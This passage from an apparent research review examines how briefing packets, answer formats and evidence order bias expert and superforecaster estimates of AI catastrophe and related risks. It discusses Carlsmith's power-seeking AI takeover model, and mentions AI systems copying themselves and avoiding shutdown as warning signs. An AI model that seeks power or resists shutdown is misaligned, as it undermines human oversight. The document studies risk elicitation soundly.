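Every row fits the published results exactly. A share of 0.4 would be ordinary for estate agents and auditors. It would mean that the list raised the experts' median by a factor of 1.4 and the superforecasters' by a factor of more than five. If both groups were equally susceptible, the list had a larger effect on the superforecasters, even though their median ended further from it. Commentators who looked for anchoring among the experts because their answer was close to 5% may have been examining the less affected group.

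Superforecasters' accuracy in the tournament doesn't support the idea that they are less susceptible, though they may be. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* that 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. The two groups performed about equally well on those short-term questions, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

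One participant, who put extinction from AI at 22%, thought instead that many others took Ord's and Carlsmith's figures as the extreme pessimists' position and didn't want to sound crazier than that. If so, the list acted as a ceiling on their estimates. Some experts clearly ignored it, since their answers ran up to near certainty. Even if the ceiling was real for others, it would hardly have changed the published median. A median depends only on how many people are above and below it, so an expert who wrote 10% instead of 22% would leave a median of 3% unchanged, though an average would fall.

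Participants could also borrow from the list without copying a number. Carlsmith got his 5% by multiplying the probabilities of six steps towards catastrophe. Another participant recalled that about an eighth of his or her group had copied this method with their own probabilities. Whatever total they reached, those people would have adopted Carlsmith's account of how a catastrophe happens, including anything it left out, and hiding his 5% would not have prevented this.

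The scoring gave participants another reason to study the list. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so for dates after 2030 the institute rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. The seven published figures, which everybody could read, were an obvious guide. The institute asked for each person's own forecast separately, and it is unknown whether predicting others' answers affected it. The best predictors were not the people whose own forecasts were closest to the listed figures. According to Hadshar, the top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, had a median forecast of 0.24%.

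The tournament recorded how forecasts changed between stages, and few people changed their minds. That can't settle whether the list influenced them either, because it was part of the question's documentation and people could have read it before making their first forecasts.

### Five per cent, or one in 15 million

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to estimate the same risks by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in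 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

No result in the literature on professional estimates comes near this. However, the institute had changed both the answer format and the examples, and either could be responsible. People rarely write a percentage below 1, so asking for a percentage may keep answers high whatever else is on the page, while asking for "1 in X" avoids that floor. The examples may also have worked as anchors. The median of 1 in 15 million is close to the figure given for a newborn becoming president, so people may have decided that extinction was a little less likely than that and chosen a number to match.

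Separating the effect of the rare examples from that of the "1 in X" format would take two more groups, one that answers in percentages after seeing the examples and one that answers "1 in X" without them. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one commenter guessed that the examples had most of the effect, and another guessed that the format did. The first proposed a test that nobody appears to have run. Some people would see the original examples as percentages (0.0003% for lightning), and others would see "1 in X" examples that were all fairly common, such as a 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident.

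The result fits the scale-distortion account of anchoring, in which a number changes how people express a belief but not the belief itself. Many respondents presumably thought that extinction was possible but very unlikely, which some people would express as 1% and others as one in ten million. If so, the survey measured how people express "very unlikely" in two notations, and neither median is much evidence of how large the risk is.

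The effect of the same change on a panel is much less clear. The institute's employee expected it to be smaller for experts, who had already formed views, and for superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that even a smaller effect could be enormous. If a change of format moved the public's estimate by nearly six orders of magnitude and the superforecasters' by only three, it would still reduce the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38% to 0.00038%.

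Morris described the institute's plans to test whether forecasters can tell very small probabilities apart, by checking their answers for contradictions and by having them forecast events in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known. The institute was also testing a method that asks forecasters whether a risk is higher or lower than a comparison value, such as the risk of being struck by lightning. Psychologists use nearly the same procedure to produce anchoring, so the choice of comparison values would need testing too. A year later, Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, still said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. No results from the planned tests seem to have come out since.

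### The re-estimation of Carlsmith's 5%

The closest a panel has come so far to re-estimating a developer's figure is a project by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters. Its forecasters read Carlsmith's report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, which included his probabilities, and gave their own. Carlsmith is not a developer and had no product to defend, but his employer, Open Philanthropy, paid for the project.

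Superforecasters, some with expertise in AI, first reviewed the report separately. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another as a team, and Carlsmith was told that other superforecasters added their judgments too. Everyone could update their forecasts one last time in May 2023, and the final figures are the medians of their latest forecasts. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. The AI systems considered are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand their own strategic position.

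| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are feasible to build by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% | 5% |
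| That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All of the above | 5% | 1% |

The totals differ by a factor of five, which suggests a moderate disagreement, but the rows above them show a much bigger one. The superforecasters thought dangerous systems were more likely to arrive than Carlsmith did, but far less likely to defeat everybody. Their figures for the first three premises multiply to 42%, against his 21%, while their figures for the last three multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%. An organiser who had asked only for the total would have missed this difference.

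Part of the gap comes from disagreement about ethics rather than forecasts. Carlsmith regards the last premise as largely an ethical question about whether a future in which AI systems hold power must be bad. A panel can expect the same events as he does and still reject his 95% estimate for that premise.

The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2%, but their overall figure is 1%, which is about halfway from 0.2% to Carlsmith's 5% on a log scale. This resembles anchoring. If it is anchoring, the index would be roughly one half, much like that of the estate agents who saw a listing price.

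The calculation doesn't work, because multiplying the median answers doesn't necessarily give the median total. If three forecasters give two premises 10% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 90% and 10%, the median for each premise is 10%, and those medians multiply to 1%. But the forecasters' own totals are 1%, 9% and 9%, with a median of 9%. The survey also asked the superforecasters whether splitting the argument into many premises had pushed their totals too low, as some critics of Carlsmith's method believe. A forecaster who agreed had a reason to give a total above the product of their own answers. The report also included Carlsmith's figures for the separate premises, so the 0.2% isn't free of his influence.

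The superforecasters' final estimate of 1% is consistent with Carlsmith's 5% having raised it, lowered it or had no effect. Without his figure, they might have said 0.2%, in which case it raised their estimate fivefold. They might have said 1% anyway, or they might have said 2% and gone lower because they distrusted a figure from somebody who works on AI risk. Treating the gap between 5% and 1% as proof of independence assumes that the figure lowered the estimate or had no effect, while treating 1% as suspiciously high assumes that the figure raised it. Only a comparison group that read the same report with the probabilities removed could have shown which of these happened. The difference between the groups would measure the effect of Carlsmith's numbers and not that of his arguments, which are a legitimate reason to change an estimate.

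A median close to a published figure is weak evidence that the figure influenced the panel. Twelve earlier reviewers of the report had also read Carlsmith's 5%, and their median was just under 3%, closer to his figure than the superforecasters' was. But their individual answers ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Those answers differ by a factor of nearly four million, so the reviewers hadn't converged, and their median could have landed near 5% by luck.

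Good Judgment also asked some questions that didn't follow the report's six steps. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, by 2070. If AGI did arrive by then, they gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, more than double the 1% they gave on Carlsmith's terms. The two estimates are compatible because the higher one covers another 130 years.

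The panel's 40% for AGI by 2070 is harder to reconcile with its 80% for the first premise, which also concerns very capable AI by that date. Carlsmith points out that a system could meet his definition and still fall short of AGI, but he leaves open whether that justifies so large a gap. His own 65% estimate appeared beside the question about the first premise and may have contributed to the gap, though the different definitions might explain all of it.

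Participants in the 2022 tournament had also seen Carlsmith's 5%, in the list of earlier forecasts, so they are not the missing comparison group for the Good Judgment forecasters who had studied Carlsmith's report. In a survey after the tournament, its superforecasters gave a 3% chance of human extinction by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070, according to Hadshar. The Good Judgment forecasters gave 6%, but their figure was for existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, and that difference alone could explain the gap.

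Carlsmith also had some influence over how the results looked. After discussion with Good Judgment, he changed a few entries in the public spreadsheet of individual forecasts. The spreadsheet listed one reviewer as answering 0.01% to several questions, although the written review had said things like "less than 0.5%". Carlsmith disclosed the changes, and they seem reasonable. A developer whose own figure was under review would need to leave such corrections to someone else.

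### The three scenarios of 2025

Panelists can also anchor on the options in a question, even when they see no published estimate. The first LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at that date, as the best match to what had happened.

In November 2025, the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objected that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists had no option for a world in which AI barely improved. The critic argued that calling this scenario "slow" would lead people to treat it as the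 minimum and so expect more progress.

One of the LEAP report's authors replied that "best matching" covered progress slower than the slow scenario, that panelists could understand this, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already happened. The author added that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. The critic was unconvinced, arguing that an option can still act as an anchor when panelists know what it formally includes.

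Neither the critic nor LEAP's author could show how large the effect was, because every panelist had seen the same three scenarios. The critic did give an example of how much wording can affect experts' answers. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, two questions about when AI would outperform humans, one about "tasks" and one about "occupations", produced median dates 69 years apart. LEAP's author replied that tasks and occupations may differ, in which case some of the gap is legitimate. The author also said that LEAP was running its own framing tests and would publish more about them.

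A separate complaint about how the institute reported the answers led to a correction. The institute had written that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. But panelists had predicted what share of the 2030 panel would choose each scenario, not the probability of each scenario. A panelist who expected 30% of that panel to choose the slow scenario would answer 30% whether he or she was nearly certain of that share or only thought it the most likely one.

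The two numbers can be the same. A panelist who is sure that the future panel will be unanimous, and who thinks there is a 23% chance that it will choose "rapid", will answer 23% if they report the average share over all the possibilities. The institute hadn't asked panelists whether they reasoned like this. A panelist with the same beliefs who reported the single most likely result would have answered 0%.

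The report's author at first defended the use of probabilities and offered only to add the words "best matching". By 2 December 2025, the institute had rewritten the result in both the report and its announcement. In the new wording, the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. An organiser who copied the earlier wording into a later panel's packet would give panelists a probability that LEAP never asked anyone to estimate.

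## How much does the choice of evidence change an estimate?

A briefing packet that contains no estimates can still change a panel's estimates, because somebody has to choose which evidence to include. Panelists should revise their estimates when they read good evidence. They go wrong when they treat the selection as if it were all the evidence, and people do this even when they know some is missing.

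### Hearing one side of a case

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, asked students to predict how jurors had voted in six legal disputes. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore for false arrest after it had him arrested for trespassing when he refused to stop talking to employees on the shop floor. Everybody read a neutral paragraph of background on each case. The students who served as jurors also read both sides' arguments, while the others read one side's arguments or none. Each student then estimated how many of 20 jurors had favoured the plaintiff, and gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true number.

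Students who read only one side's arguments predicted more jury votes for that side than students who read both, although they could have corrected for this. Brenner and colleagues told them repeatedly that the jurors had read both sides, and that chance had decided which side they themselves would read. The arguments contained no facts beyond those in the background paragraph. On average, students predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after reading only the plaintiff's arguments, 9.5 after reading only the defendant's, and 11.3 after reading both.

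The one-sided readers were also slightly more confident. Their ranges averaged 10.4 votes wide, against 11.1 for the jurors, who had read everything. Somebody who knows that half the arguments are missing should give a wider range. The one-sided readers' predictions were as accurate as the jurors' when they had read the defendant's side and less accurate when they had read the plaintiff's. Brenner and colleagues suggest that confidence depends mainly on how consistent the available information is. One side's arguments agree with each other, as do the arguments in a developer's own case that its model is safe.

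In a later experiment, actors delivered the arguments on video for about four minutes a side, and the gap between people who heard only one side and people who heard only the other grew from 2.8 votes to 4.9. The bias was largest in cases where both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, and small where the jurors nearly all agreed. AI risk looks more like the close cases, since well-informed people's estimates of it differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

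In another experiment, a short question removed much of the bias. Before predicting, half of the students rated whether the missing side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap was 2.7 votes among these students and 7.1 among the rest. The students who were asked rated the missing arguments as only slightly weaker on average, which suggests that the others were biased more because they hadn't thought about the absent side than because they had dismissed it.

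Including the other side's arguments in the packet is the more obvious remedy, but its success depends on how good those arguments are. McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) found that a weak case for one side of a dispute often made people more confident in the other side. A packet that pairs a developer's polished argument with a weak summary of the objections could therefore favour the developer more than a packet with no objections.

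The participants were students with no stake in the cases, and they predicted votes rather than very small probabilities. A shift of 2.8 votes out of 20 is 14 percentage points, but we can't tell from that by how many factors of ten a one-sided packet might raise or lower a 1% risk estimate.

### A public event about extinction

One recent survey measured a similar change in estimates of AI risk itself. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

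*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people surveyed before and after the event. The survey asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. This overstates the change, because the bands are wide and 54 of the 89 people chose the same band both times. The average, calculated from band midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

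People who knew less about the subject moved further:

| Familiarity with the topic before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started from similar estimates, so the newcomers' larger shift was not just a result of having more room to move. Their confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole sample.

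The survey can't show how much of this the talk caused, because it had no comparison group and people answered before and after the whole evening, which included counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and half of them are missing from the comparison. Those who came had chosen an event with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Some may have felt they were expected to give a higher answer the second time. People answered the question about familiarity only after the event, which could have changed how much they thought they had known beforehand. The fall among experts is based on two people.

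Newcomers heard more that was new to them, so a larger change in their estimates is not in itself a sign of bias. The worry is that their estimates might have moved just as far the other way after hearing a persuasive sceptic for 13 minutes, and nobody has run the event that way.

### One panel, several test results

Packets about a particular AI model consist largely of test results. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how an estimate of harm should depend on such results in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). The experts considered a criminal group that has already got into a large company's systems by email fraud and now needs working malware. They were given a starting figure of 25% for the group's chance of success without AI, taken from professional forecasters in another study.

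The experts then looked at five hacking puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. For each puzzle, they had to assume it was the hardest one the criminals' AI model could solve. They read a description, gave an estimate, discussed it in one of two groups and revised it. Seven experts took part to the end, but Murray and colleagues dropped answers from two who had misunderstood the question. The table shows the average final estimates of the five experts with an answer for every puzzle.

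| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A (3 experts) | Group B (2 experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Group A's estimate went from 28% to 72% depending on which result the experts had to assume, while Group B's rose by only 12.5 points. On the hardest puzzle the two groups were 34 points apart, although they had read the same page. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B reasoned that puzzles are tidy, isolated problems, unlike real attacks, which are messy. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard a puzzle was to whether it resembled a real network.

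Five people are too few to tell whether the discussions created this split or the groups already contained people with different views. Either way, a test result had a large effect only on people who thought it measured something relevant. A packet that explained why puzzles are a poor guide to real attacks might lower an estimate about as much as one with a weaker test result.

The experts also knew they were supposed to react to each new puzzle, and they saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, which some felt had nudged their estimates upward. The estimates might have differed less if separate groups had each seen a single result. In a follow-up on ransomware, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) found that nine experts disagreed more about how much AI would help attackers when they assumed it could solve harder puzzles.

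The same kind of question produces larger relative changes when the risk is small. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

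Most of those surveyed did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Suppose one forecaster held both of the median views. If p is the probability that AI passes the test and q is the risk if it doesn't, then

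0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × q.

Because q can't be negative, p can be at most 20%. So the forecaster's 0.3% assumes that AI will probably fail the test, and it should rise to 1.5% once the forecaster learns that AI has passed. If an organiser repeated the survey and left the result out of the packet, a forecaster who hadn't heard it elsewhere would give a figure that is a fifth of what their own reasoning implies.

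Information about safeguards mattered nearly as much. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting round their models' restrictions and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders. A packet could therefore lower an estimate considerably if it described such safeguards but did not mention a lapse, such as the eleven months in which Anthropic's filters were off for contractor chats.

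People may not respond to a result the way they say they would. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a panel of forecasters who learned a real result. The nonprofit Active Site had randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with AI models or with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The median forecaster had expected 27% and 12%.

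Of the 65 forecasters who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 in the second survey, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial may not account for all of the change, because the second survey came three months after the first and the forecasters had seen each other's estimates by then. There was no comparison group that repeated the survey without learning the trial's result.

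Active Site first approached the institute in August 2025, so this survey came after o3 had matched the virologists. The experts in the earlier study had said that such a result would raise the risk to 1.5%. The new panel's starting median was still 0.3%, even though it was estimating the risk of a slightly broader event that included $1 trillion in damage. The two panels contained different people, and some members of the second may not have heard about o3 or may have thought the test less relevant. But the comparison gives some reason to suspect that answers to "what if" questions overstate how much people change their estimates when the evidence arrives.

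Taken at face value, the two panels' answers would put the risk at about 1.5% for readers who know only o3's test score and about 0.2% for readers who know only the trial. The test score and the trial result are both accurate, and both concern models from 2025. Choosing only one of them could change the estimate by a factor of seven, whether an organiser does so unintentionally for lack of space or a developer does so deliberately.

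### Taking the evidence away

Nobody can yet check these risk estimates, so the studies show that evidence changed people's estimates but not whether it made them more accurate. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) avoided this problem by having panels predict something that could be checked, how well various AI agents had scored on cybersecurity benchmarks. Each panel had five AI panelists, all running on the same language model but given different professional backgrounds, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. For each prediction, Lorenz and Fritz hid one score and showed the panel the others.

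They repeated this with four packets. One contained only numbers and did not name the agents or the benchmark. A second added a description of the benchmark, a third added the agents' names instead, and the fourth added both. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Numbers only | Full packet |
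|---|---|---|
| Cybench | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| CyberGym | −0.40 | 0.92 |
| BountyBench | 0.30 | 0.71 |

The negative correlations probably come from the method, not from bare numbers misleading the panels. A panel that knows nothing about an agent will guess near the average of the visible scores. Hiding a high score lowers that average and hiding a low score raises it, so the guesses are lower for high-scoring agents than for low-scoring ones.

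Most of the improvement came from the agents' names, and the description of the benchmark made little difference. Without names, one panelist fitted the missing score into gaps between the numbers. With names, it reasoned that GPT-4o belonged between a weaker agent and a stronger one. A name is almost no evidence in itself, but it lets a panelist use what it already knows. The panels were not simply remembering the scores. When Lorenz and Fritz asked two of the models for the Cybench scores without a packet, the models were wrong by 13 and 19 percentage points on average, compared with less than 5 with the full packet. Human panelists might likewise gain more from learning which model a packet is about than from reading several pages on how a test works.

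This is good evidence that relevant information improves estimates, at least for AI panelists, but it doesn't show how slanted information affects them. Lorenz and Fritz removed whole categories of information, favourable or not. They never removed only the strongest agents' scores, for example, which would have made the hidden agent's rivals look weaker than they were. Correlation might not reveal the effect of slanted information, because it would stay at 0.97 even if a slanted packet added 20 points to every prediction. The average error would reveal it, but can be calculated only where the true scores are known.

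Lorenz and Fritz also came close to measuring a packet effect directly. They had an AI panel estimate how much melting ice sheets will add to sea levels, then ran a fresh panel with the same instructions plus measurements taken after 2018. The new medians were 11% to 28% lower. For the year 2300 under strong warming, the estimate fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. That is a large change, given that the new measurements cover at most six years and depart from the earlier trend by only 0.1 or 0.2 millimetres for each ice sheet, less than the margin of error. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the change was the right size. The measurements came before everything else in a labelled block, so the panelists may have inferred that they were important.

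An ambiguous question in the briefing had a bigger effect. In a reconstruction of the ransomware study, the briefing listed 30% as the share of victims who pay and $550,000 as their average payment. The question about the average ransom did not specify whether to include victims who pay nothing. Nine human experts answered for victims who pay, and their median began at $550,000. In both AI panels, four of the five panelists multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, the average over all victims. Once Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, every panelist started within 6% of $550,000. For the weakest AI capability, the clarification raised the GPT-5.1 panel's median from $180,000 to $575,000.

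The discussion stage made the misreading worse in the panel running on Claude Opus 4.1. The only panelist with the intended reading saw that its estimate was an outlier and cut it from $575,000 to $275,000. The panelists didn't mention the multiplication in their written reasons, and Lorenz and Fritz found it only in the models' reasoning traces, the working that a model produces before it answers. An organiser who relied on the written reasons, as the organisers of a human panel must, would have missed the cause.

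### Eighty hours of reading

The 2023 adversarial collaboration between sceptics and people worried about AI risk is the best evidence that briefing materials have little effect on people with settled views. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% after a median of 80 hours' work. The median worried participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20% after a median of 31 hours.

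In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the two groups' estimates began 250 times apart and ended 167 times apart, which closes about 7% of the gap on a log scale. Argument may account for less than that, because three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said that policymakers and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the continued disagreement. The paper presents the project as an exploration of the limits of such collaborations.

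A packet that takes an hour to read could still change estimates, even though 80 hours of material barely moved the sceptics. The participants saw the strongest arguments from both sides, and opposing arguments can cancel out. Brenner's students also gave middling answers when they read both sides, but moved when they read only one. No group in the collaboration spent eight weeks with only one side's material. The organisers had also picked people who disagreed strongly and put them in opposing groups, which may have made them more reluctant to change their minds than ordinary panelists.

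The sceptics were generally unconvinced by theoretical arguments with many steps, but said they would change their estimates if AI systems demonstrated dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves to other computers and avoiding shutdown. To show how informative the better questions were, the institute describes a sceptic who starts at 1% and would move to 3.4% if a certain event happened by 2030, or to 0.4% if it did not. A packet reporting the event would lead this sceptic to an estimate about eight times as high as a packet ruling it out would. Risk reports from developers contain a good deal of this kind of evidence.

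The worried group and the sceptics would change their estimates in response to different evidence. The most informative questions for the worried group were about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. An organiser who left out the results on alignment might therefore see no change in the sceptics' estimates and wrongly conclude that the omission didn't matter.

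Changing the question brought the two groups' estimates far closer together than the reading did. When the institute asked about a wider set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

It is also unclear whether the sceptics should have changed their estimates. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that if a long argument fails to persuade people with a record of good predictions, it is a strong sign that the argument is weak. On that view the sceptics responded correctly to poor evidence, but they may instead have given good evidence too little weight. The size of the change is the same in both cases, so a panel doesn't show good judgement just by hardly reacting to its packet.

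The collaboration also asked about AI in general, which most participants had thought about before they arrived. A panel reviewing a developer's figure would have to judge one new model, perhaps over a year or two of use. A panelist who has for years put the risk from AI at 0.12% may never have considered how much of that risk comes from that one model, and would have little information beyond the briefing packet.

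## Does the order of the evidence change an estimate?

Two organisers could choose the same evidence and get different estimates if one puts the developer's reassuring argument first in the packet and the other puts it last. An order effect is a difference in the final estimate caused only by the order of the evidence. Researchers have found order effects in physicians, auditors and language models, but they disagree about whether the first or last item counts for more.

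The order of the evidence makes no difference under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, and the product is the same in any order. Suppose a panelist starts at 1% and reads a worrying test result that triples the odds of catastrophe and an account of safeguards that cuts them to a third. If the test result comes first, the estimate rises to about 3% and returns to 1%. If the safeguards come first, it falls to about 0.33% and returns to 1%. The safeguards may matter more to someone who knows what the test found, but a consistent reader allows for that in both orders and reaches the same estimate.

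*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) defines a primacy effect as earlier information mattering more, and a recency effect as later information mattering more. Neither is always a mistake, because the order can itself be informative. For example, a reader could reasonably assume that an organiser puts the most important evidence first. If readers know that a coin toss decided the order, they no longer have this reason to give evidence more weight because of its position.

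### The belief-adjustment model

According to Pietsch and Messier (2017), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting*, most research on order effects in accounting relies on a model that the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. In their belief-adjustment model, a person holds a current belief S, between 0 and 1, and adjusts it for each new item. The adjusted belief is then the starting point for the next item, so people anchor on their own last opinion. Write e for the strength of an item, also between 0 and 1:

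after evidence against the claim: S_new = S − α · S · e

after evidence for the claim: S_new = S + β · (1 − S) · e

The parameters α and β are the person's sensitivity to evidence against and for the claim, respectively. Evidence against the claim lowers belief in proportion to S, the person's current belief, so belief falls further in someone who is nearly convinced than in someone who already doubts. Evidence for the claim raises belief in proportion to 1 − S, the gap between current belief and certainty. An item therefore moves people more when it contradicts what they have just come to believe, which psychologists call a contrast effect.

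Suppose a person starts with a belief of 0.5 and sees one item of evidence for and one against, each with a strength of 0.4, and both sensitivities are set to 1. If the evidence against comes first, belief falls by 0.5 × 0.4 to 0.3, then rises by 0.7 × 0.4 to 0.58. If the evidence for comes first, belief rises by 0.5 × 0.4 to 0.7, then falls by 0.7 × 0.4 to 0.42. In both cases, the final belief is on the side of 0.5 that the last item supports.

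With both sensitivities at 1, the gap between the two orders equals the product of the two strengths, here 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, wherever the belief started. Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990) point out in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* that the model predicts order effects only for mixed evidence, so there is no gap if both items point the same way.

The calculation assumes that people revise their belief after every item. If they give only one answer, at the end, they may instead treat the first item as the starting point and adjust once for everything else, which favours the first item. Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to fall back on item-by-item revision when the material was too complex to take in together. They also expected a long series to favour early items, because readers tire and because each new item is a smaller share of what they have already read.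 For mixed evidence, Pietsch and Messier summarise the predictions like this:

| Evidence | People answer after each item | People answer once, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Last item dominates | First item dominates |
| Short and complex | Last item dominates | Last item dominates |
| Long | Pull towards the first items | Pull towards the first items |

### Physicians, auditors and investors

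*A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) describes an experiment from 1998 in which 315 physicians estimated the chance that a woman had an infection. They answered once after reading her complaint and again after each of two further sets of information:

| Order | Complaint only | After the first set | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination, then laboratory tests | 67% | 78% | 51% |
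| Laboratory tests, then history and examination | 67% | 44% | 59% |

The final answers differ by eight points, and the last item has the most influence, as the model predicts. The laboratory tests reduced the physicians' belief by about 35% in one order and 34% in the other, almost exactly the proportional fall in the formula. The history fits less well, because it closed 33% of the distance to certainty when it came first but only 27% when it came last. If it had closed 33% both times, the second group would have ended at 63%, so the model overstates the order effect by about half.

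The same paper argues for a different explanation, which uses the mathematics of quantum theory to describe how people switch between points of view as they consider different kinds of evidence. In a study of 291 mock jurors, this model fitted the answers better than two older models with the same number of parameters. The evidence that order affects judgement is still stronger than the evidence for why it does.

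Many of the other tests come from auditing. Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016), in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment*, ran two experiments with 253 experienced auditors in total from one of the largest accounting firms in Germany. The auditors judged whether a company could stay in business. They gave too much weight to the most recent evidence (a recency effect), both when they answered after each item and when they saw all of a complex set of evidence before answering. Auditors who scored higher on a questionnaire about scepticism were less affected. *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing* also reports a recency effect, among 57 auditors who read two favourable and two unfavourable items about a company's internal controls, with either pair first.

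*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) supported two further predictions: recency appeared when the evidence conflicted, and it was larger when the items were further apart. Recency also persisted after training designed to help people understand the task.

The model's prediction for long series has been less accurate. It predicts that early items will have more influence, but Pietsch and Messier cite three studies of non-professional investors reading a long series of company news, and all three found recency. Pietsch and Messier suggest that the news items were too simple to tire the readers and too few to make a new one seem negligible. That may be right, but if "long" can mean different things in different settings, the model is hard to refute and of little use for predicting how a panel will react to a hundred-page packet.

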